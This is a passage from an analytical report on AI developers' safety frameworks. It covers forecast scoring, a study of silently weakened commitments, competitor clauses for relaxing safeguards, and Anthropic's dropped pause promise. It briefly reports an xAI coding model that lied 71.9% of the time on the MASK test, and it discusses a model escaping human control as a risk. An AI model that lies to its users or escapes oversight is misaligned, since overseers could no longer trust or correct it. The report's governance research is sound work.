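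If all these rivals had given probabilities, there would be a standard way to compare them. The Brier score measures the average squared distance between forecasts and outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of events, pᵢ is the probability a forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is a perfect score, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

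A case from Armstrong shows why this is useful. In a royalty negotiation between a forecasting institute and its publisher, the chance that the talks would end in a cancelled contract was 12% according to unaided judgement and 42% according to role-play. The contract was cancelled. Both methods gave an agreement the higher probability, so both would be wrong in a simple count of correct forecasts. The Brier score is about 0.77 for unaided judgement and 0.34 for role-play. The role-play forecast was much better, though still worse than a forecast of 50%.

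The flat guess is also hard to beat under this score. Suppose eight out of ten changes weaken a commitment. Someone who gives every change an 80% chance of weakening one scores 0.16 without knowing anything about the individual changes. To do much better, they would have to know which two won't weaken a commitment.

The games can't be given a Brier score because the facilitators gave no probabilities, and anyone who assigned them now would already know what happened. Scoring predictions as hits, partial hits and misses is cruder, but there is a precedent for partial credit. Green asked five people to rate, from zero to ten, how useful each possible forecast would have been. For the football dispute, which led to a long strike, one rater gave ten points to a forecast of a long strike, eight to a medium strike, four to a short strike and zero to no strike. On average, role-play forecasts scored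 6.6, game theorists' forecasts 4.3 and options chosen at random 4.1.

### A fairer game

A game designed to predict changes to safety frameworks would begin with each company team writing its own framework. The team would set thresholds, name the safeguards it would need, and say what it would do if those safeguards weren't ready. In each later turn, it could keep the framework, tighten it, loosen it with an explanation, loosen it without disclosing the change, or break it without changing the text. The facilitators could then count how often teams chose each option.

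The game would need consequences for rewriting a safety commitment. Other players could represent employees who might resign, customers, journalists who compare the old version with the new one, and a regulator with the power to fine. The game would also have to continue after the most advanced system was ready, so that a team could wait three months and find out what it had lost. To learn whether competition causes teams to weaken their commitments, the facilitators could run the same scenario with a close rival for half of the groups and a distant one for the rest. Green called for more research on conflicts that are still unresolved. Similarly, the facilitators should publish their results, with probabilities, before the companies issue their next revisions.

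Part of this could be done without human players. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which language models make monthly decisions for six AI companies, a regulator and several kinds of investor. Each company divides its budget between research, safety and its product. Unlike in Intelligence Rising, carelessness can hurt a company in the middle of the game. In one run, the leading company lost 36 percentage points of market share in a single round because of a critical incident.

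Dave and colleagues propose, but have not run, a version of the simulation about voluntary safety commitments. A company would promise to spend a share of its budget on safety, and the regulator would audit it some rounds later and penalise a broken promise. The company could promise too much, promise too little, or make a credible promise. This would show whether audits lead companies to keep their promises in the simulation, and how incidents and market share affect the result.

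The proposal has no move for amending a promise, the move that matters most for safety frameworks. The simulation leaves out the companies' internal tests for dangerous capabilities, so no model could cross a threshold and trigger a commitment. Dave and colleagues describe the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses rather than predictions. Language models may also act out what people expect of AI companies, as some human players do.

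## How often commitments were weakened, and whether developers said so

When developers revise their safety frameworks, they weaken existing commitments about three times as often as they strengthen them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared twelve pairs of successive versions, commitment by commitment. The companies' own accounts of these revisions described most changes only vaguely or not at all.

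These counts show how well a forecaster could have done by always predicting a weakening. They are also much of the evidence for scoring the say-do gap and secret-breach predictions.

### How Zhu traced the changes

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the frameworks of the same twelve developers that Stelling and colleagues scored. Five had issued only one version, so there was nothing to compare. The other seven were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver. The latest text is version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, published in July 2026.

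Zhu counted as a commitment any statement in which a company commits itself to a practice, including weakly worded ones ("we may") and plain descriptions of what the company does. For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the newer one and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Zhu then searched the newer version for commitments that had no counterpart in the older one. The resulting list has 710 entries, 173 of which are new commitments.

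Many edits to a framework, such as renumbering a section, change nothing important. Zhu called a change material only if it altered what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how firmly it binds the company, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a test result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material. So is dropping an item from a list that begins with "including", because that list defines what the company promised to cover. A company can shorten a list that begins with "for example" without changing what it has to do, because that list only illustrates the promise.

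Weakenings include removals and moves to another document. If a change made a commitment stronger in one way and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as a weakening. Leaving out the 54 mixed changes lowers the share of weakenings from 75% to 70%.

Zhu then compared each material change with the company's account of the revision, such as a change log or a blog post. Zhu counted a change as announced if the account would tell a reader that this commitment had changed and in which direction. It was partially announced if the company named the commitment, or the kind of commitment, without saying how it had changed. It was silent if the company published an account that did not mention the change, whatever the motive.

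There are two versions of the silent revision rate, depending on how one treats the partial announcements:

Strict rate = (S + P) / M

Lenient rate = S / M

Anthropic's first revision, from version 1.0 to 2.0, contained 79 material changes. The company announced 35, partially announced 32 and did not mention 12. The strict rate, which counts both the partially announced and the unmentioned changes, is 44/79, or 56%, and the lenient rate, which counts only the unmentioned ones, is 12/79, or 15%.

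### Which way the commitments moved

Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 weakened them. The table gives figures for each developer and separates out revisions made before 2026. The rates at which developers did not mention a change also cover new commitments.

| Developer | Weakened before 2026 | Weakened in all traced revisions | Silent, strict | Silent, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
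| Anthropic | 47 of 57 (82%) | 103 of 117 (88%) | 62% | 24% |
| OpenAI | 30 of 32 (94%) | 30 of 32 (94%) | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind | 17 of 23 (74%) | 23 of 39 (59%) | 63% | 27% |
| xAI | 19 of 32 (59%) | 43 of 66 (65%) | No account | No account |
| Meta | None traced | 11 of 24 (46%) | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft | None traced | 9 of 13 (69%) | 86% | 62% |
| Naver | None traced | 11 of 15 (73%) | 71% | 25% |
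| All | 113 of 144 (78%) | 230 of 306 (75%) | 64% | 30% |

The 75% is a share of the changes, not of all the commitments. The older versions in the twelve pairs contained about 537 commitments, and the companies left about 230 of them materially unchanged. A commitment therefore had about a 43% chance of becoming weaker in a given revision, so a prediction that every commitment would weaken would have been wrong more often than right.

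The 75% also leaves out the 173 new commitments. If all of them count as strengthenings, only 48% of the changes were weakenings. Counting them all this way is generous, because a new commitment might be worded as something a company "may" do, and a promise to do something new doesn't replace a lost promise to wait. But the new commitments matter for Meta, whose 2026 revision added 57 while weakening 11 and strengthening 13. The 75% covers only promises the companies had already made, which are what the games are about, so it doesn't measure whether the frameworks as a whole became weaker.

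The count also doesn't reflect how much each promise mattered. Microsoft used to promise to discuss how to improve its framework every six months, and now promises to do so at least every twelve months. That counts as one weakening, and so does Anthropic dropping a promise to pause training.

Zhu did not code why companies made the changes, so on these figures alone the games' general prediction can earn only partial hits.

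### What a simple forecast would have scored

The figures from before 2026 make it possible to calculate Brier scores for the flat guess. Developers weakened 113 of the 144 existing commitments that they materially changed, and strengthened 31. A forecaster who gave every change a 90% chance of being a weakening would have missed by 0.1 on each weakening and by 0.9 on each strengthening:

(113 × 0.1² + 31 × 0.9²) / 144 ≈ 0.18

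Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave every change a 50% chance of being a weakening would have scored 0.25, and one who gave every change a 100% chance would have scored about 0.22. The best possible score from giving every change the same probability is about 0.17, which requires using 78%, the share of changes that turned out to be weakenings. Nobody could have known that figure in October 2024, but a forecaster who guessed 90% would have done almost as well.

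Forecasters would have to score clearly below 0.17 to show that they could tell which commitments developers would weaken. Someone who knew exactly what share of its commitments each of the four developers would weaken would have scored only slightly better than that, at about 0.15.

The 2026 revisions are a fairer test, because a forecaster could have calculated the 78% at the end of 2025. Using 78% as the forecast for each of the next 162 changes gives a score of about 0.20. That is worse than before because the share of weakenings fell to 72%, but it is still better than the coin flip.

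All these calculations treat each change as a separate forecast, although changes to the same document are not independent trials. The 144 changes come from only six revisions by four companies, and one of those revisions contains a single material change. When a company decides to make its policy more flexible, its drafters may soften twenty commitments for the same reason, and anyone who foresaw the decision would get all twenty right. If all the changes within each revision were linked in this way, the 144 changes would provide only as much evidence as six independent trials.

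The same problem affects the main result. Zhu gives a 95% confidence interval of 70% to 80% for the share of weakenings, which is too narrow if changes within a document tend to go the same way. If we count whole revisions instead, weakenings were the majority in nine of the twelve. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, that would happen in at least nine of them about 7% of the time. This is decent evidence that developers tend to weaken their commitments, but it is much less strong than 230 out of 306 suggests. No single developer accounts for the result, since leaving out any one of them gives a share between 67% and 78%.

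### What developers said about the changes

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. The other companies published accounts of the remaining eight, which contained 392 material changes, including new commitments. Zhu found that they announced 140 of these changes, partially announced 134 and did not mention 118. This gives a strict rate of 64% and a lenient rate of 30%.

The partial announcements are typically lines in a change log about a whole class of commitments. For example, a company might report that it had changed its procedural commitments without saying which ones or how. The result also depends on how finely one divides the text. Zhu repeated the calculation for whole sections of the frameworks, counting a section as announced if the company announced any change in it. On that basis, 49% of the sections were unannounced on the strict reading and 20% on the lenient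 one.

Developers disclosed some kinds of changes more often than others. On the strict reading, 78% of changes to governance, such as which body inside the company reviews a decision, were silent. So were 53% of changes to what a company must do after a given test result and 46% of changes to which dangers it will test for. Zhu did not check whether chance could explain these differences.

Long explanations could still leave out many changes. Anthropic published about 14,000 words on the change to version 3.0, its largest revision, but did not mention 27 of the 86 material changes. Companies that listed more separate items tended to leave out less, though eight revisions are too few to be confident of this. Anthropic has also published redlines, copies of the policy with every edit marked, for five smaller revisions. Zhu traced one of them in full and found that it showed all five material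 changes. Without the redline, two of the five would have counted as silent on the strict reading.

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, because a redline does not show which edits matter. Neither California nor the European Union requires this.

Zhu's most suggestive finding is that developers' silence depended on the direction of the change. On the strict reading, they were silent about 70% of weakenings (130 of 187) and 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). On the lenient reading, the gap shrinks to 33% versus 30%. Developers were about equally likely to leave out either kind of change altogether, but when they did mention a change, they were clearer about it if it strengthened a commitment.

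Even the strict difference comes mostly from one company. In Google DeepMind's two traced revisions, all 23 weakenings were silent on the strict reading, compared with 6 of 17 strengthenings. At the other companies combined, 65% of weakenings and 59% of strengthenings were silent. Weakenings were more often silent than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions, but several of those comparisons involve only two to four strengthenings. In the eighth, Anthropic's first revision, strengthenings were more often silent.

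### How reliable the coding is

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, first coded all 710 entries using Zhu's written rules and quoted the relevant passages from both versions. Zhu then decided 244 entries individually and accepted Claude's coding of the other 466 after checking a sample of 45, which led to one correction.

Claude then repeated the first pass three times without seeing the earlier results. For 249 entries, at least one run differed from Zhu's decision. Zhu re-examined these entries, had new copies of Claude code them again without seeing the earlier decisions, and settled the remaining disagreements.

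The re-examination barely changed the share of weakenings (77% to 75%) or the strict rate of silence (67% to 64%). The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, mostly because Zhu decided that many changes first coded as silent were partially announced. The lenient rate is not very reliable, since a second reading of the same documents cut it by almost half. It would be safer to conclude that developers left somewhere between a third and two thirds of the changes at least partly unexplained than to rely on the 30% figure.

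Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 entries. Their codes almost completely matched Zhu's on which changes were material and whether they strengthened or weakened commitments. Agreement on whether companies had announced the changes was about 0.6 on Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. In this sample, the two models classified 77% and 78% of changes as weakenings, compared with Zhu's 85%, so Zhu's overall figure may be slightly high.

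Zhu wrote the rules and the hypothesis, and no other person coded the changes independently. Models from the same family may make the same mistakes. Anthropic is also one of the companies examined, which could be a reason to distrust results favorable to it, but 88% of its changes were weakenings.

Zhu left seven of the nineteen pairs of consecutive versions out of the main count. Five were revisions for which Anthropic published redlines. Leaving them out makes sense when measuring how often developers weakened commitments without saying so, because a redline shows every edit, but it also excludes them from the overall share of weakenings. Zhu traced one of the five as a check and found four weakenings and one new commitment. The other two omitted pairs were Anthropic's change from version 2.0 to 2.1 and Google DeepMind's first revision. If that first revision mostly tightened the framework,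 the 74% for Google DeepMind before 2026 makes the company look worse than it should.

### Scores and watchdogs

Unlike Zhu, who counted what happened to companies' promises, Stelling and colleagues scored how much each framework promised at a single point in time. They gave every company between 0% and 100% on each criterion, with lower marks for phrases like "we may consider" than for firm commitments. One or two researchers made the first assessment and two others reviewed it.

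Anthropic and OpenAI had the two highest scores and also the largest shares of weakenings in Zhu's count. A company that starts with detailed promises has more commitments it can weaken than one that promised little. Meta's lower share of weakenings, 46%, therefore does not show that its framework is stronger than Anthropic's.

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working, so the researchers could compare the scores before and after. They describe several changes that lowered the scores, such as firm wording that became discretionary. Without a change log and reasons, they argue, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has learned something or is backing away from a commitment. They contrast this with Anthropic's version 3.0, for which the company explained its reasoning at length.

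This is useful support for Zhu because people rather than models judged the texts. But it covers only two of the twelve pairs, and Zhu used some of the same examples to develop the coding rules. Zhu's counts also include changes that the other researchers had no reason to list. In the same two revisions, xAI strengthened ten commitments and weakened 17, while Google DeepMind strengthened seven and weakened 17.

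The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, runs a site called Watchtower that logs edits to the companies' safety policies, including unannounced ones. Zhu calls it the closest existing effort but notes that it does not measure how common such edits are.

The group's findings show that outsiders can notice an edit quickly. In March 2025 it reported that Anthropic had deleted its White House commitments from its website, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company still intended to honour them. Journalists can also find such changes. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* compared the company's May 2025 policy with its first one and found that the company had dropped a promise to define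 the next safety level in advance.

In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher discusses the Watchtower cases and distinguishes companies that evade their rules, ignore them or change them. xAI is the example of a company that ignores its rules. Its August 2025 framework set a 50% limit on how often a model may lie in a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model made for coding.

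The main example of alleged evasion is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI treated the model as having "High" hacking ability, and the Midas Project said this should have triggered safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected this interpretation but conceded that its framework was ambiguous. The dispute was over public documents, including the safety report published with the model, in which OpenAI had already explained its interpretation.

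### Two explanations for the silence

Zhu considers two theories of why a company might leave changes out of its own account. The first is structural secrecy, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan used to explain why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In a large organisation, people specialise, and nobody sees how small deviations add up. The staff who write a change log know which changes they intended, and describe the revision by theme. They may never notice that a sentence they rewrote for clarity also removed a duty. This would leave gaps in the account, but there is no reason to expect them to favour the company.

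The second theory is decoupling. John Meyer and Brian Rowan, and later Nils Brunsson, described organisations that keep official rules partly for show and work differently in practice. Under this theory, such an organisation would publicise new safeguards and say less about the ones it relaxes.

Zhu argues that the many partial announcements fit structural secrecy, while the greater silence about weakenings fits decoupling. The second claim is weaker because the difference depends on the strict reading and comes mostly from Google DeepMind. For most of the companies, little explanation is needed beyond structural secrecy. Even a real difference would not prove that anyone meant to mislead because, as Zhu points out, the people who write change logs may be keener on the new measures they worked on.

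The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is the strongest evidence for decoupling. The company announced it in a post titled "Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework", but Zhu found that 17 of the 23 material changes to existing commitments were weakenings, none of them fully announced. The company also added eight commitments and strengthened several others, so the title had some basis, but the post made the changes look much more favorable than a comparison of the two versions would.

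### Scoring the two predictions

The say-do gap prediction scores a partial hit for that revision, because Google DeepMind's changes to the text fell short of what it said about them. It scores another for xAI's release of a model above the company's own limit. Zhu's figures don't show a clear say-do gap at the other companies. They can't establish a full hit for any company, because that would require evidence from inside the company, which change logs don't contain.

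The evidence for the secret-breach prediction is more mixed. Of the 230 weakenings, developers clearly announced 57, partially announced 69, and did not mention 104, including all 43 of xAI's. The unmentioned weakenings, nearly half of the total, partly fit the prediction, while the clearly announced ones, about a quarter, count against it.

The silent changes were not always minor. Zhu's list of them includes Anthropic's October 2024 softening of its original pause promise. When Anthropic gave up pausing unilaterally in February 2026, it openly explained why. By late March 2025, Meta had replaced the framework it published in February with an edited file under the same version number, which no player in the games had the chance to do. Zhu found two material changes in the edited file, one of which narrowed the range of models the framework covered.

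Still, a silent edit is a poor match for what players did in Intelligence Rising. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a secretly broken treaty, a breach that other teams could discover only by spying. A company that edits its framework publishes the new version, so anyone with both versions can easily find the change. The company has also changed its promise rather than broken it. A silent edit resembles concealment if the company relies on readers not to compare the versions, but nothing in Zhu's data shows that companies were doing so.

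No full hit has come to light, although a secret breach is easier to imagine with models used only inside a company. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said that one of OpenAI's internal models appeared to have met the "Critical" threshold for hacking, and Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, agreed. If they are right, OpenAI would break a promise still in force by continuing development before specifying safeguards for that level. However, both were interpreting OpenAI's framework from outside and could not test the model themselves.

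## Clauses that let a developer relax safeguards when a rival does

Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has let the company lower its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published similar competitor clauses.

### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI can use its clause when a rival has a model at the "High" or "Critical" level in one of the areas it tracks, such as biological weapons or hacking, and has not put comparable safeguards in place. The company reasons that such a model would already have raised the risk, so OpenAI's own safeguards could prevent less of the harm. The exception covers only the area in question, so a rival's poorly safeguarded hacking model would not allow OpenAI to relax its protection against biological weapons.

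Before lowering its safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival's model exists and lacks comparable safeguards. It must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, which it says is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", and share information to support the claim that they are more protective.

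The clause sets no deadline for the public acknowledgement and no date for restoring the old safeguards. OpenAI's safeguards would only have to be slightly stronger than the rival's. The clause also doesn't say who decides. Under the usual procedure, OpenAI's leadership does, so nobody outside the company has to agree that OpenAI has met the conditions.

The trigger is also wider than OpenAI's public summary suggests. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that announced the clause, mentions only a rival that releases a high-risk system, but the framework also covers a rival that only develops one. OpenAI would find it much harder to confirm anything about a rival's unreleased model.

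OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose, including any public evidence about those models' safeguards. None of the four conditions applies to this judgement. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major releases, so a comparison that decided the matter should appear there. But the company could give some weight to a rival's model without changing any official requirement, which would leave it no adjustment to announce.

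### Google DeepMind's comparison with other models

Google DeepMind published a broader exception ten weeks before OpenAI's clause. In the February version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". The exception applied to the whole framework rather than a single safeguard, and Google set no conditions for using it.

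In September, Google removed that sentence and instead made comparisons with rivals part of particular decisions. Under version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the company prepares a safety case, a written argument that it has reduced the risk enough, before it releases a model that has crossed a threshold for misuse. In the safety case, Google can take into account whether another company has released a model that crosses the same threshold with less effective protection. Google reasons that its own release would then be less likely to add much risk.

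Google also changed when it can accept weaker protection against theft of a model's weights. In February, it could do so if similar models were widely available and had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. In September, it loosened the condition to require only that similar public models had weaker security. A lack of demonstrated harm is at least some evidence that a capability is tolerable, but a rival's weaker security shows only that a thief could get a similar model elsewhere.

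Google left the comparison out of the factors for deploying models that could greatly speed up AI research, although it can still use the comparison when deciding how to secure those models' weights. For a model that could fully automate the work of any of its teams working on AI capabilities, Google recommends much stronger security, but stresses that the whole field would have to adopt it.

An unnamed internal governance body at Google decides whether a safety case is adequate. Google does not promise to tell the public if a rival's weak safeguards influenced the decision. It aims to inform government authorities if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but a model that passed its review would not normally fit that description. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, keeps the comparisons and extends them to new, lower thresholds.

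Stelling and colleagues lowered Google DeepMind's score because of the September change, and wrote that the February version contained no such provision. They are right about deployment decisions, but the February version did contain a much broader sentence, which Google removed. The September text therefore made an existing idea narrower and easier to use.

### Anthropic's earlier exceptions, and Meta's threshold

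Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues show in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025). The policy's example was a situation in which a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent, and AI could help to stop it. Even then, Anthropic would act only in consultation with government authorities.

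The October 2024 version did not require an emergency of that kind. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or Anthropic expected it to do so soon, and this posed a serious risk to the world. The company argued that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. But it no longer had to consult the government before lowering its safeguards. This exception remained until February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) put its commitments about competitors in an appendix.

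Williams and her colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI found comparisons with competitors' models in at least six of the thirteen frameworks companies had published by October 2025. They reviewed xAI's framework but list no such comparison for it.

Meta's comparison is the hardest to notice because it is part of the threshold. Under the company's first framework, a model reaches the "critical" level only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur "without this particular model". Once a rival's model can do the same damage, Meta's model arguably isn't critical, so Meta would have no safeguard to relax and no change to announce. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons doesn't change when rivals' models improve, because the company compares its models with the tools of 2021. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a choice between a standard fixed at a point in time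 and marginal risk, the risk that a model adds. Williams and colleagues point out that it is unclear how Meta applies its definition.

| | Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | OpenAI, since April 2025 | Google DeepMind, since September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | A rival has a "High" or "Critical" model without comparable safeguards | A similarly capable public model has weaker protection |
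| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | An unnamed internal governance body |
| Disclosure | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own | Acknowledge the change and support the claim of stronger safeguards | No public acknowledgement |
| What limits the change | No minimum stated | Safeguards stronger than the rival's, and no meaningful rise in overall risk | Risk at an acceptable level; security may merely match that of others |

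### An example with three developers

Suppose developer A releases a model that crosses the threshold for biological weapons, and developers B and C have similar models. On a scale from 0 (no safeguards) to 100, B and C both start at 80. Both have a clause like OpenAI's, and each stays five points above the rival it cites to be sure of remaining more protective. The table shows how far B and C could then lower their safeguards, leaving aside the condition about overall risk.

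| A's safeguards | B, citing A | C, citing B | C, citing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 50 | 55 | 60 | 55 |

If A has no safeguards, B can drop from 80 to 5. If C compares itself with B, it has to stay at 10 or above, and B cannot then cite C to go lower. The duty to stay more protective than the rival therefore keeps companies with such clauses from undercutting one another. But C can cite A instead and drop to 5 as well, so the duty protects the public well only if A has reasonable safeguards of its own.

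It also lets each newcomer lower the floor. If A is at 50 and a fourth developer arrives at 20, B and C can both drop to 25. Under a rule that allows a company to match others, like Google DeepMind's for security, they could drop to 20.

If A later improves its safeguards to 60, B would have to raise its own again, provided its duty to stay more protective than A continues after the adjustment. OpenAI does not say whether it does. If A has published its model's weights, it may be unable to improve that model's safeguards, because users can remove them and A can't recall the copies.

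When A has no safeguards, then, whether B may relax its own depends almost entirely on the condition that B must not meaningfully increase the overall risk. That condition should be hard to meet if the danger is that a model escapes human control. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing such an event. If the risks are independent, the chance rises to 1 − 0.99², or about 2%, with two of these models and to about 3% with three. B would nearly double the risk by following A, so it could hardly claim that the increase wasn't meaningful.

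The condition is weaker against deliberate misuse. A terrorist who can already use A's model might gain little from B's. But B's change would add no risk only if the terrorist knew about A's model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues think using both would probably bring some benefit, because different models have different strengths.

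Small increases can also add up. Suppose the yearly chance of a biological attack is 2% after A's release, and B calculates that relaxing its safeguards would raise it to 2.1%. B decides that this increase is not meaningful and relaxes them. C then makes the same decision about an increase from 2.1% to 2.2%. After ten such decisions the chance is 3%, which is 50% higher than at the start, although no company accepted an increase of more than 0.1 percentage points. A developer could avoid this by measuring the increase from a fixed date, but OpenAI's clause does not require that.

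### What one company can know about another

The example assumes that B knows how good A's safeguards are. In practice, B would have to establish that A's model has crossed the threshold, that its safeguards are weaker, and that following A would not add much risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably. Judging another company's model is harder than judging one's own, and when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether its own model had crossed the threshold for stronger protection.

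A company may keep some safeguards secret for security or commercial reasons, and an outsider who tests its model may not see everything the company did before release. Two companies can also reach the same level of protection by different methods. A developer may therefore overlook safeguards that a rival has, and competitive pressure gives it a reason not to look very hard. Developers have sometimes tested one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, and this could make the comparison more reliable, although a careless rival is probably the least likely to cooperate.

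### The criticism, and a reply

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, responded to OpenAI's revision by saying that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, also quoted Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, who said that OpenAI was signalling that nothing AI companies say about safety is "carved in stone", and that competitive pressure governs their decisions. Neither man discussed the four conditions in the remarks quoted. Goldman and Kahn themselves wrote that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause does not make clear whether a rival's release could override OpenAI's promise to halt development of such a model, so theirs is one possible reading.

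Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport regulation also compares a new system with existing ones, but it requires the new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art, whereas a competitor clause can make the most careless company the standard.

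They also suggest that using such a clause could increase a developer's legal liability, because it would be hard for the developer to claim that a risk was unforeseeable after recognising it and installing safeguards. Their analogy is a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mining company could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold them all liable.

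Even without the clause, OpenAI would face the same pressure after a rival's release, and it could quietly break its promise or rewrite the framework without meeting any of the four conditions. If the company publishes an exception in advance and has to announce when it uses it, outsiders have something to check. Such an exception may also be more believable than an absolute promise. According to Stelling and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum has noted that fixed thresholds could put a developer at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

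This defence works much better for OpenAI than for Google DeepMind, whose exception is less limited and less open. It also depends on the clause leaving the pressure unchanged, but employees who want to keep a safeguard after a rival's release now have to argue against something company policy explicitly permits. The pressure may also be weaker than the companies believe, because strong safeguards can attract customers and staff.

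### Whether anyone has used a clause

As of early December 2026, no developer is known to have announced that it lowered its safeguards under a competitor clause. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI hasn't used its clause, since it would have to acknowledge an adjustment publicly. The clause was still in force in September 2026, when Zhu completed the comparison of frameworks. The Safety Advisory Group could still have given some weight to other companies' models in an ordinary review, without any announcement.

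A rival's weak safeguards could have decided the outcome of a safety case at Google DeepMind without anyone outside the company finding out, so the lack of an announcement is very weak evidence that this hasn't happened. The same is true of Meta, where a comparison with other models could lead the company to classify a model as below the threshold.

### What the games foresaw

The general prediction was correct for Anthropic in October 2024, Google DeepMind in February 2025 and OpenAI in April 2025. Each company made its commitments less binding and gave competitors' conduct as the reason. This success is qualified, because the companies argue that their safeguards would achieve less if others had none. They don't say that keeping the safeguards would lose them business. Williams and colleagues suspect that this is also a concern, but didn't find it stated in any framework.

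The games deserve only modest credit for predicting competitor clauses. Such a clause is close to a company-policy version of the rule in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, where each team sets its precautions based on what the others do.

The cost-shifting prediction is a partial hit for all three companies because each reserved the right to drop safeguards that its rivals lack. Google DeepMind's call for the whole field to adopt strong security doesn't make it a full hit, since the other companies would be paying for their own protection, not Google's. Anthropic's promise to press for regulation would have applied only if it had used its exception.

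The games did worse at predicting the form of the change. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe players who signed agreements and then cheated in secret. The published results mention no team that announced in advance when it would stop keeping a promise. OpenAI did announce this, both in the framework and in the post that introduced it, so the prediction of secret breaches was wrong about OpenAI's clause.

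Anthropic's first policy was a better guide to the form of these clauses than the games were. More than a year before the games' results appeared, Anthropic had written in it that a reckless competitor might justify looser restrictions. A careful reader might have guessed that Anthropic would widen this exception and that other companies would write their own, though that would have been a bold guess in 2023, when the exception covered only an imminent global catastrophe. OpenAI's first framework, published three months after Anthropic's policy, contained nothing similar, and neither did Google DeepMind's in May 2024.

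## Promises to pause or withhold a model, and what replaced them

Anthropic promised in September 2023 to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It kept some form of that promise until February 2026, then replaced it with a narrower one that applies mainly while the company has a significant lead over its competitors. No team in Intelligence Rising held back finished radically transformative AI (RTAI) for safety reasons, so if the games are a good guide, promises to wait should be among the first that developers drop.

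### Anthropic's promise from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's first policy defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more dangerous. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" of its models or delay releasing new ones if it could build a more dangerous model before it could meet the requirements of the matching level, according to the text quoted by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The promise had no time limit and, except in an extreme emergency, did not depend on what other companies did.

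In October 2024, Anthropic made the promise more flexible. If a model needed stronger safeguards than the company had ready, Anthropic could use interim measures, such as blocking some of the model's answers, as long as they gave the same level of assurance. This is reasonable if the measures are as good, but Anthropic's own executives decided whether they were. In its change log, reproduced in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company described the revision as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

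In March 2025, Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the tests for the next safety level before it reached the current one, because dangerous capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". This affects the promise to pause, because a company can't pause at a threshold it hasn't defined. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had earlier cited the dropped promise as evidence that the policy would lead to conditions for halting development.

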